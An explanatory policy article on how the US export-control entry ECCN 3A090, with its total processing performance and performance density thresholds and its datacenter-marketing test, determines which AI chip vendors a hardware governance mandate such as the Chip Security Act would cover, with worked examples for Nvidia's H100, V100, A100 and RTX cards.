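# How export-control definitions of AI chips decide which vendors a hardware governance mandate covers

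## Why does a chip definition decide which companies are bound?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip used mainly for neural network arithmetic, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies that build large AI systems run thousands of accelerators in datacenters. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of accelerators, chiefly to China. Some lawmakers and researchers also want to require governance features in or alongside the chips, such as a way to check a chip's location.

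A law of that kind, called a governance mandate, needs a coverage definition, meaning the words and numbers that determine which products the duty applies to. Most proposals take theirs from 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips on the US export-control list. BIS wrote that entry to control shipments. A company whose chips fall outside it would have no duty under a mandate that used it, however much AI work those chips do.

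### The features on offer

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual case for working through hardware, which is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Supply is also concentrated. Nvidia leads in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and a few firms, including ASML of the Netherlands, in manufacturing equipment. The workshop behind the report considered chips that could report how much computation a training run used, check or limit how many other chips they connect to, run only with a valid cryptographic license, or help prove their own location. Location verification is the feature closest to becoming law.

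One form of location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A server at a known site, called a landmark, sends the message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark. The method gives only an upper limit on distance, since a slow reply may come from a faraway chip or from a nearby one on a congested network.

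Nvidia already has a tool along these lines, called Fleet Intelligence. It assesses location from server telemetry and communications latency, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out GPUs. The tool covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for noncompliance. Nvidia's policy binds only its own customers, so other vendors' chips carry no such condition unless those vendors choose it or a law imposes it.

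Some proposed measures require no change to the chip. The version of the Chip Security Act in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, counts on-site audits and periodic attestations as chip security mechanisms, along with ping-based location checks. Others still need research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, in this group. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A coverage definition that Congress adopts now may therefore have to work for features on chips that haven't been designed yet.

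As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense authorization bill. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the final approval needed on December 3. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Negotiators expected to release the full package within days. Congress, which has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, still had to pass it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the push to bipartisan criticism of how the administration has policed chip sales to China, which intensified because of a November scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

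### Why the law has to say which chips

Almost any processor can multiply matrices, including the ones in phones, laptops and cars. High-end datacenter AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. A duty on "chips" would therefore apply almost entirely to products that nobody in this debate worries about.

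A duty on "chips used for AI" has a different problem, because the seller often does not know the use at the time of sale and the buyer can change it later. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them to train AI systems, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Congress could also list products by name, but the list would go out of date with every product generation, and a vendor could avoid it by releasing a slightly different model. Drafters have tended to prefer properties that an engineer can work out from the design. BIS already maintains such a definition and companies already know how to apply it, which largely explains why bills borrow it.

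### How export classification works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items. Each entry on the list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group and the last three digits identify the specific entry. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware, as opposed to software or technology. A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99, and in most situations it ships without a license.

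An exporter can get a product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) by asking the manufacturer, working it out from the technical specifications, or requesting an official ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A manufacturer that has exported the item before probably already has the number, according to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, so the first answer will often come from the manufacturer rather than BIS. If a governance mandate used an ECCN to define which chips it covers, the company that might be bound would normally make the first judgment on whether the mandate applies to it.

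Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends little on what the vendor calls it. The entry's text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) mentions GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, programmable logic and application-specific chips together. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reduces the test to three criteria: the chip's total performance, its performance for a given area of silicon, and whether the vendor designed or marketed it for datacenters. 3A090 can therefore cover one chip but not another with the same arithmetic performance if one of them is a gaming product.

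A chip's classification does not by itself determine whether exporting it requires a license. CSET explains that the requirement also depends on the destination and the buyer, so a 3A090 chip may need a license for one country but not for another. A mandate can adopt the chip definition without adopting these licensing rules. Huizenga's amendment, for example, applies to covered chips going to any foreign country, although the Secretary of Commerce may vary the required mechanism by region and by party. A vendor could therefore have to include a security mechanism in a chip that it can export without a license.

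### The definition and the trigger

A governance mandate binds a vendor only if the vendor's product meets the coverage definition and the vendor does something that triggers the duty, such as exporting, selling, manufacturing or operating that product.

Tarnwick designs three chips in Texas, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces them in Arizona. Tarnwick sells the Anvil, a large accelerator for training AI models, to a cloud company in Malaysia. It sells the same company the Tack, a small card for running finished models. It sells the Vault, a faster version of the Anvil, only to an American cloud company for a datacenter in Ohio.

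Suppose a mandate requires a governance feature on every exported chip that meets 3A090. Tarnwick must provide the feature for the Anvil, which meets the definition and is exported. It has no such duty for the Tack, however many it exports, because the Tack's performance falls below the 3A090 threshold. The Vault is the most powerful chip and easily meets the definition, but Tarnwick has no duty for it either because the chip stays in Ohio. A competitor that made only chips like the Tack, or sold only at home, would fall outside the mandate even if the law had no exemption naming it.

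Lower thresholds would bring in the Tack but not affect the Vault, while a duty on every sale would bring in the Vault but not affect the Tack. Proposals to widen a mandate often fail to distinguish these two changes, and a bill can easily adopt the one that misses the vendor its sponsors had in mind.

The trigger also determines which company in the supply chain carries the duty. The Arizona foundry would be responsible for the Anvil and the Vault if the trigger were manufacture, and the cloud companies would be responsible if it were operation. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to bind a company that fabricates covered chips but does not design them, or to apply any requirement to covered chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate, likewise requires location verification before a chip's export, reexport or in-country transfer.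 A reexport moves the chip from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it to a different party within the same foreign country.

An export trigger can still reach the Vault indirectly. If the American cloud company moves its Vault servers from Ohio to Frankfurt, it becomes an exporter of covered chips. If the required feature depends on a secret key or on firmware inside the chip, the cloud company will probably have to get the feature from Tarnwick. Large customers with datacenters on several continents may therefore insist on the feature for all their chips, and a vendor that never exports might build it for commercial reasons. This is a guess about buyers' behavior, and a vendor whose customers all operate only domestically would not face this pressure.

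When a foreign company rents time on the Vault over the internet, the chip stays in Ohio, so nobody has exported it. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers, and Eastland reports that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 took a first step toward blocking their access to clusters large enough to train advanced models. Such a rule restricts who may use a chip but doesn't require the chip to have any particular feature.

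### Terms for reading a chip's specifications

Why the Tack falls below the line is a matter of engineering, and a few terms make it easier to follow.

Throughput is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, usually given in trillions. The basic step in AI work is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which the industry counts as two operations. Vendors quote the theoretical peak, which real programs seldom reach.

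Chips store numbers either as integers (whole numbers) or as floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large or small values. The bit length is how many binary digits each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less computation to process. Many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a throughput figure is hard to interpret without the bit length.

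Dense arithmetic carries out every multiplication, while sparse arithmetic saves time by skipping some multiplications by zero. Vendors sometimes advertise a chip's sparse performance, which can be double its dense performance, but BIS counts the dense figure.

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one chip package may hold several dies. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometers, and newer nodes generally fit more transistors into each square millimeter. At about 16 nanometers and below, manufacturers typically use non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. BIS counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors when it measures a chip's area for 3A090. CSET treats performance per unit of area as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is.

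Training sets a model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, and its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory. Designers raise that rate with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor.

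A chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory can be good at inference, but the performance thresholds that 3A090 sets for processors measure only arithmetic. A separate paragraph of the entry controls high-bandwidth memory, but the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes memory that shares a package with a logic chip when the package's main function is processing. Fast memory inside an inference chip therefore doesn't count toward whether the chip meets the definition.

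## How is a chip measured against ECCN 3A090?

ECCN 3A090 uses two numbers to test chips that vendors design or market for datacenters. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do each second, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The test for other chips is looser, and 3A090's paragraph on high-bandwidth memory uses a separate measure.

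The current thresholds date from October 2023. One complaint about the rule that created the entry a year earlier was that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed, but it replaced the old conditions with the simpler paragraphs a and b, partly to make the calculation easier.

In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the whole entry to fix one row of its licensing table, and it has changed the surrounding rules several times since. A January rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also uses TPP to decide which applications to ship chips to China or Macau can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The chip's TPP must be under 21,000, and the application must meet other conditions, including a cap on memory bandwidth. An April rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) concerned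 what foundries must presume about the chips they export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a larger change in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule replaced the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips with narrower ones, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Neither the rule's summary nor the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions new thresholds or formulas, so the February 2025 figures still appear to be in force. The rule also uses TPP in its new license requirement for datacenters, which applies when a datacenter gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

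### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication followed by an addition) the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Datasheet figures usually include this doubling already, so an advertised figure then only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

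In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out the extra speed that many chips gain from shorter numbers.

Some chips multiply numbers of different bit lengths, such as a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one. The entry uses the longer input's length, so this operation counts as 16-bit. The length of the running total doesn't matter, even though chips often keep it in a longer format to limit rounding errors.

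The entry uses the theoretical peak, which an engineer can calculate from the design by multiplying the steps each unit completes per clock cycle by the number of units and the clock speed. For example, Nvidia's V100, a datacenter GPU from 2017, does most of its AI arithmetic in blocks called tensor cores. Each first-generation tensor core performs 64 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The V100 has 640 of these cores and runs at up to 1.53 gigahertz, which gives 62.7 trillion steps per second. Doubling that and multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 2,005. Nvidia advertises a rounded 125 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,000.

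BIS also assumes that the peak equals the highest figure the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", where "annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual". Outsiders can therefore do the calculation easily. A dispute could arise if a vendor advertised less than the chip's theoretical maximum, since the entry doesn't specify which figure applies. The theoretical maximum is probably the safer reading, because the entry defines MacTOPS that way and mentions the brochure only as a way to find it.

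Only dense performance counts toward TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's sparse mode works when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Using the sparse figure from an Nvidia datasheet typically gives a TPP twice the correct value.

If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the entry uses the highest value, so a vendor can't lower its chip's score by advertising it mainly for a format in which it is slow. This rule matters more as chips add shorter formats, as Nvidia's tensor cores did in 2024 with native support for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. If a chip ran three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, its TPP would be the 4-bit figure, which would be 50% higher than the 8-bit one.

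Finally, a chip's TPP under the entry is the sum of the TPPs of all its processing units. A chip with one unit that scores 1,000 and another that scores 700 has a TPP of 1,700. CSET explains that the regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packages on one circuit board, so a vendor has to calculate TPP and density for the whole board. A vendor therefore can't avoid the control by splitting a large processor into several packages on the same card.

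### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimeters. That area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. In a November 2023 briefing that CSET cites, a BIS official said that the whole of each such die counts, including its caches (small, fast memories next to the processing units), but that separate memory stacks in the same package do not.

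Where a designer puts the memory can therefore change the result. For example, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 400 mm² die has a density of 5. If the designer adds 250 mm² of cache to the die, the density falls to about 3.1, even though the chip does as much arithmetic as before. Under the thresholds below, 3A090 covers the first version but not the second. Putting the same memory in a separate stack would leave the density at 5.

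Density is also harder for outsiders to check than TPP, because vendors advertise throughput but don't always publish die areas. CSET examined more than 100 chips and could not calculate density for some of them because it could not find their areas. Without the area, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the entry applies to a chip, unless its TPP is very high or very low.

### The thresholds

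Paragraph a of the entry covers a chip that meets either of these conditions:

- a.1: a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a.2: a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

Paragraph b covers a chip that meets either of these:

- b.1: a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92
- b.2: a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92

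Under export law, the practical difference for datacenter chips is that only those in paragraph b can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The paragraphs overlap slightly, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 meets both a.1 and b.2. CSET's summary of the rules puts every datacenter chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under paragraph a, the stricter one. A governance mandate that borrowed both paragraphs would cover the chip either way.

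### Working out the Nvidia H100

Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022. The fastest of its several versions is a module called the SXM. Its datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit ones, both with sparsity, according to a footnote.

Halving the H100's figures gives its dense performance. At 16 bits, this is 989.5 trillion operations per second, or about 495 MacTOPS, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits, dense performance is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the same TPP because the H100 runs exactly twice as fast at half the bit length.

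The datasheet also lists 67 trillion operations per second for 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations. That figure would give a TPP of 4,288, which is under the a.1 threshold. But the entry uses the highest value, so the H100's TPP is 15,832. The H100's general-purpose cores are much slower at this kind of arithmetic, and including them would not change the classification.

The H100's single logic die measures 814 mm². TSMC makes it on a process with non-planar transistors, so the die's whole area counts, but the area of the memory stacks beside it doesn't. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 814 gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H100 meets a.1 with more than three times the required TPP, and it also meets a.2.

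The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each. This is close to the 758 H100s calculated from the datasheet figure.

The same die can have a different TPP in another product. Nvidia sold the H100 as a plug-in PCIe card with fewer active cores and advertised 1,513 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second for that card. This works out to a TPP of about 12,100 and a density of about 14.9. CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished product.

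### Which datacenter chips fall outside

Density is TPP divided by die area, so a datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,600 stays below a density of 3.2, and outside the entry, only if its dies total more than 500 mm². The table applies this calculation to each range of TPP for datacenter chips.

| TPP | Density at which 3A090 does not apply | Die area this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any | Any |
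| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Over 500 mm² at 1,600, rising to about 750 mm² just under 2,400 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Over 1,500 mm² at 2,400, rising to about 3,000 mm² just under 4,800 |
| 4,800 or more | None | No area is large enough |

The V100 falls in the second row. Its die measures 815 mm², which gives a density of about 2.5, so 3A090 doesn't cover it even though Nvidia built it for datacenters. Nvidia's next major datacenter GPU, the A100 of 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 on an 826 mm² die and narrowly meets a.1.

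The required area doubles at a TPP of 2,400, where the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. A datacenter chip with an 800 mm² die and a TPP of 2,390 falls outside the entry, but 3A090 would cover a version that was 1% faster. The rule about circuit boards can have a similar effect. Two V100s on a single board would have a combined TPP of 4,000 at the same density of 2.5, which meets b.1, although neither V100 meets it alone.

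Die size also has a physical limit. The lithography machines that print chips onto silicon expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 mm²) at a time, and an ordinary die has to fit within that area. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's dies had often approached this limit, which led the company to combine several dies in one product from its 2024 Blackwell generation onward.

A single die can therefore stay outside the entry with a TPP of up to 2,400, as long as it is very large. A chip with a higher TPP needs at least two dies to stay outside. Two dies of the maximum size, 858 mm² each, have a combined area of 1,716 mm², which at a density of 1.6 allows a TPP of about 2,745. The vendor would pay for twice as much silicon and get only 14% more TPP than with a single die. It would need four dies to get close to a TPP of 4,800, which is less than a third of the TPP of one H100 die.

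A vendor might still accept this if the extra area held something useful, such as a lot of on-die memory. For most new designs, though, the third row of the table probably describes a product nobody would want to make.

### Why BIS added density

The October 2022 version of the entry also had a performance threshold equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. CSET suggests that officials worried about Chinese companies buying larger numbers of weaker chips that each fell below that threshold, and wanted to lower it to 1,600. A threshold of 1,600 alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued datacenter chips, which the government did not want to control. On CSET's account, BIS added the density and datacenter tests to lower the threshold without catching these products.

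Density suits this purpose because it stays the same when a chip is cut into smaller pieces. If a designer splits the H100 into four equal chips, each has a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But each also has a quarter of the original area, so the density is still 19.4 and a.2 covers all four. The V100 has about half the TPP of one of these quarters and four times the area, so a.2 doesn't cover it.

The 5.92 threshold is consistent with the size limit on dies, though the entry gives no reason for it. Dividing 4,800 by 5.92 gives 811 mm², close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. A company that can reach a TPP of 4,800 on one full-size die must therefore achieve a density of about 5.92 or higher. The a.2 condition covers the smaller chips the company could make with the same technology. The A100, with a density of about 6.0, is also just above the threshold.

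The protection against splitting doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If the designer cuts the H100 into ten pieces instead of four, each has a TPP of about 1,583 and an area of about 81 mm². The entry covers none of them, although the ten together match the H100's theoretical arithmetic performance. The entry would cover them if all ten were on one circuit board, but a buyer could put them on separate boards and connect the boards with cables.

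This gap is more serious for some workloads than for others. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and links between boards are much slower than the wiring inside a die, so ten small chips would probably train a model more slowly than one H100. Slow links matter less if each chip can run its own small model. BIS dropped the interconnect threshold in 2023, so the speed at which chips communicate no longer affects whether the entry covers them.

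The density limits also exclude fewer chips with each new generation. In roughly five years, the density of Nvidia's main datacenter GPU rose from about 2.5 for the V100 to 6.0 for the A100 and 19.4 for the H100, while the die stayed nearly the same size. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. The entry's thresholds don't adjust automatically, so they cover a growing share of new products unless BIS raises them.

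At the H100's density, a chip would need only about 82 mm² of silicon to reach a TPP of 1,600, and it would easily exceed the density threshold. Coverage of a new datacenter chip made on a recent process therefore usually depends only on whether its TPP reaches 1,600, unless memory takes up much of the die. A mandate based on 3A090 would cover the makers of most large new datacenter accelerators and exclude vendors whose chips each have less than about a tenth of the H100's TPP, however many they sell.

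### Chips with only planar transistors

Dies from older manufacturing processes, whose planar transistors lie flat on the silicon, don't count toward the applicable area. If all of a chip's logic dies are planar, the applicable area is zero and the density formula divides by zero.

This makes no difference for a chip with a TPP under 1,600, which the entry doesn't cover, or for one at 4,800 or more, which a.1 covers at any density. Between these figures, the text doesn't specify whether the chip is covered. One reading is that a chip with no defined density can't meet a density condition, so 3A090 doesn't apply. The other is that density grows without limit as the area shrinks toward zero, so the chip exceeds every threshold. The first reading makes more sense if, as CSET says, density is a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because the second would put the oldest technology in the strictest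 paragraph.

Few planar chips are likely to have a TPP above 1,600, so the gap probably matters little for exports today. A mandate that copied the formula could close the gap by adding one sentence on how to treat a chip with no applicable area.

A package that mixes older planar dies with newer non-planar ones can also have an oddly high performance density. Suppose a vendor has a datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,800 on a planar die, and adds a 30 mm² non-planar die to manage communication. The formula counts the planar die's arithmetic in TPP but leaves out its area, so the density is 1,800 divided by 30, or 60, about three times that of the H100. Read literally, the formula puts this slow chip in 3A090.a because of a small die that does none of its AI arithmetic.

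## What changes if a chip is not designed or marketed for datacenters?

A datacenter chip can meet 3A090 with a TPP as low as 1,600. Any other chip meets it only with a TPP of at least 4,800, regardless of performance density, because Note 2 to the entry excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. A gaming chip with a TPP of 5,000 is still covered because it meets 3A090.a.1.

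On the most natural reading of Note 2, a chip counts as a datacenter chip if it is either designed or marketed for datacenters. A vendor therefore can't take a chip designed for datacenters out of the entry by advertising it to gamers, and advertising a gaming chip for servers brings it in. Note 2 also has no qualifier such as "mainly", so a chip advertised for both desktops and datacenters probably counts as a datacenter chip.

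For most new chips, staying out of the datacenter category triples the TPP a vendor can offer before 3A090 applies.

### Two gaming cards and a workstation card

The GeForce RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card when it went on sale in 2022. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second for it, which gives a TPP of about 5,284, so the entry covers the card even though Nvidia made it for gamers. The RTX 5090, which replaced it in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700.

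In December 2023 Nvidia launched a reduced version for China, the RTX 4090D, which has the same die with 11% fewer active cores. Its TPP is about 4,708, or 2% below the threshold, so as a gaming card it falls outside 3A090. If Nvidia advertised it for datacenters, the card would meet a.2, part of the entry's stricter paragraph, because its performance density is well above 5.92.

Workstation cards are harder to classify. Nvidia sells the RTX 5000 Ada Generation, which has a TPP of about 4,178, to engineers, designers and others who need a powerful desktop. But the card's fan blows hot air out of the back of the case, so it is easier to fit several side by side in a server. Nvidia also supports the card with software that lets remote users share one GPU, and companies often run that software in datacenters. Note 2 has no category for workstations, so the card either is a datacenter product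 that meets a.2 or falls outside the entry.

The table adds the L40, which Nvidia does sell for datacenters. All four cards use the same die design, which measures about 609 mm².

| Card | Advertised 8-bit sparse operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Result if not a datacenter chip | Result if a datacenter chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 5,284 | 8.7 | Paragraph a, license exceptions possible | Paragraph a, no NAC or ACA |
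| RTX 4090D | 1,177 | 4,708 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 | Paragraph a, no NAC or ACA |
| RTX 5000 Ada | 1,044 | 4,178 | 6.9 | Outside 3A090 | Paragraph a, no NAC or ACA |
| L40 | 724 | 2,896 | 4.8 | Outside 3A090 | Paragraph b, license exceptions possible |

If the RTX 5000 Ada counts as a workstation product, 3A090 covers the L40 but not a card with 44% more TPP.

### The two license exceptions

A license exception lets an exporter ship an item without the license it would otherwise need, provided the shipment meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception in October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split it in two. NAC still requires exporters to notify BIS in advance, but the new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), does not.

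The Bureau of Industry and Security bars both exceptions for any datacenter chip that meets paragraph a. Both exceptions remain available for datacenter chips that meet only paragraph b, and for non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Whether NAC or ACA applies depends on the destination and the buyer. NAC applies to exports and reexports to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. It also applies to sales to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. ACA applies to other destinations and to transfers within Macau or a D:5 country.

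The November 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* limited ACA to two other groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, apart from those in-country transfers. BIS extended ACA to the rest of the world in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule made the license requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide. The November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight name two license exceptions that the 2026 rule removed, and neither is NAC or ACA, so NAC and ACA probably survive. An exporter should still check whether ACA's list of destinations has shrunk again.

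To use NAC, an exporter needs a written purchase order (unless it is sending a commercial sample) and must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. One notice can cover repeat shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the quantity and value in the notice. Under the text in force in December 2025, the exporter had to give BIS:

- the item's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth
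- a datasheet or other document showing how the vendor designed and marketed it
- all NAC confirmations and licenses for that end user in the past 12 months
- whether the items will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the finished cluster's total TPP and whether outside companies will use it

The November 2024 version didn't require information about memory bandwidth, past approvals or clusters. With these later additions, BIS can consider how a buyer plans to use a gaming card as well as how Nvidia advertises it.

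BIS has 25 calendar days from registering the notice to respond. This period pauses during a government shutdown, a catastrophic event or a system failure lasting several days. An exporter can't treat silence as approval. On the 25th day, BIS uses its tracking system either to issue a confirmation number or to notify the exporter that it must apply for a license.

Meeting the technical conditions doesn't guarantee a confirmation. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that it would require a license application for any notice that raised national security concerns, which could arise from the type of item, the quantity, the end user or the end use. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips for the same reason. Each notice may name only one end user, a distributor cannot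 be a party to it, and the approval covers only the exporter that filed it.

Those conditions suit a sale of servers to a known company much better than a shipment of gaming cards. Card makers usually sell through distributors and shops, and don't know who the final buyers will be. This may be partly why Nvidia made the RTX 4090D instead of relying on NAC for the original card.

After a refusal, the exporter can still apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on TPP and memory bandwidth for case-by-case review of sales to China. The RTX 4090 is far below both limits, with a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 gigabytes per second against a cap of 6,500.

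### What a mandate should refer to

A governance mandate could apply to every exported chip that meets 3A090, or only to exports that need a license. These two rules would cover different RTX 4090 exports, because whether the chip needs a license depends on the sale.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which exports of advanced GPUs needed a license before the November 2026 rule added five more. The requirement also applies to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever they are located. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Selling an RTX 4090 to a German company in Munich therefore normally needs no license, but selling one to a Chinese company's subsidiary there does, unless an exception is available.

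The table compares three ways of drafting the duty.

| Sale of an RTX 4090 | Duty on every exported 3A090 chip | Duty where the EAR require a license | Duty where BIS has issued a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a German company in Germany | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| To a Chinese company, after BIS confirms NAC | Applies | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| To a Chinese company, after BIS refuses NAC and grants a license | Applies | Applies | Applies |

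Lawyers could disagree about whether a shipment made under a license exception counts as one that requires a license. The exception authorizes a shipment that would otherwise need a license, which suggests that the underlying requirement still exists. But a vendor could reasonably argue that it was never required to get a license for that sale. A drafter can avoid the dispute by stating whether shipments under an exception count.

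A chip can be exported to Germany without a license and later travel to China. If a location-verification duty covered only licensed exports, that chip would have no mechanism for detecting the move. But a duty on every exported 3A090 chip would put a security mechanism in gaming PCs across Europe. Sponsors who want to cover only datacenter chips would have to exclude other chips expressly, because the ECCN alone doesn't exclude them.

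Requiring a feature built into silicon also creates a timing problem. A chip's TPP is largely fixed once its design is finished, but the vendor can change how it markets the chip at any time. If Nvidia started advertising the RTX 4090D for datacenters next year, new exports of the card would meet 3A090, but Nvidia could not add a circuit to dies it had already made. A mandate that vendors can meet with firmware or audits would handle such a change better than one that requires new hardware.

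### Evidence of design and marketing

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" in the entry. Its most concrete guidance is the documentation it wants with a NAC notice. In the 2023 FAQs, it asked for a datasheet or other document showing whether the item was for "datacenter or consumer use". A workstation card fits neither description well. In the later regulation, the Bureau drops "consumer" and asks only whether the item is for datacenters, which is closer to Note 2.

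Product pages and datasheets are the most direct evidence of marketing. If a page recommends a card for server racks or cloud providers, the vendor would find it hard to argue that the card is not marketed for datacenters. These documents are also the easiest evidence to change, since a vendor can delete a sentence without altering the product.

It is less clear whose marketing counts, because Note 2 does not specify that it must come from the chip's designer. Nvidia supplies GPUs to other companies that make and sell finished cards, and a server builder may advertise a machine full of gaming cards. If anyone's marketing counted, one server builder could change the classification of a chip that thousands of shops sell to gamers. The designer's marketing seems a more workable test, perhaps along with marketing the designer encourages or pays for.

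Form factor and cooling are better evidence of design, because changing them costs money. A typical RTX 4090 takes up three or more expansion slots and has large fans for a roomy desktop case. The L40 takes up two slots and has no fan, because the server pushes air through it. Nvidia also sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a Workstation Edition with fans and a Server Edition without them. Both editions have a TPP of about 8,000, so the entry covers them, but only the Workstation Edition has a plausible claim to NAC or ACA.

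This evidence concerns the finished card, whereas 3A090 classifies integrated circuits. A strict reader could argue that Nvidia designed the shared die partly for datacenters, because it also used the die in the L40. That reading would bring the RTX 4090D and most other gaming cards that share a die with a server product under the entry. It would also leave Note 2 with little effect, so BIS probably means the product the vendor sells.

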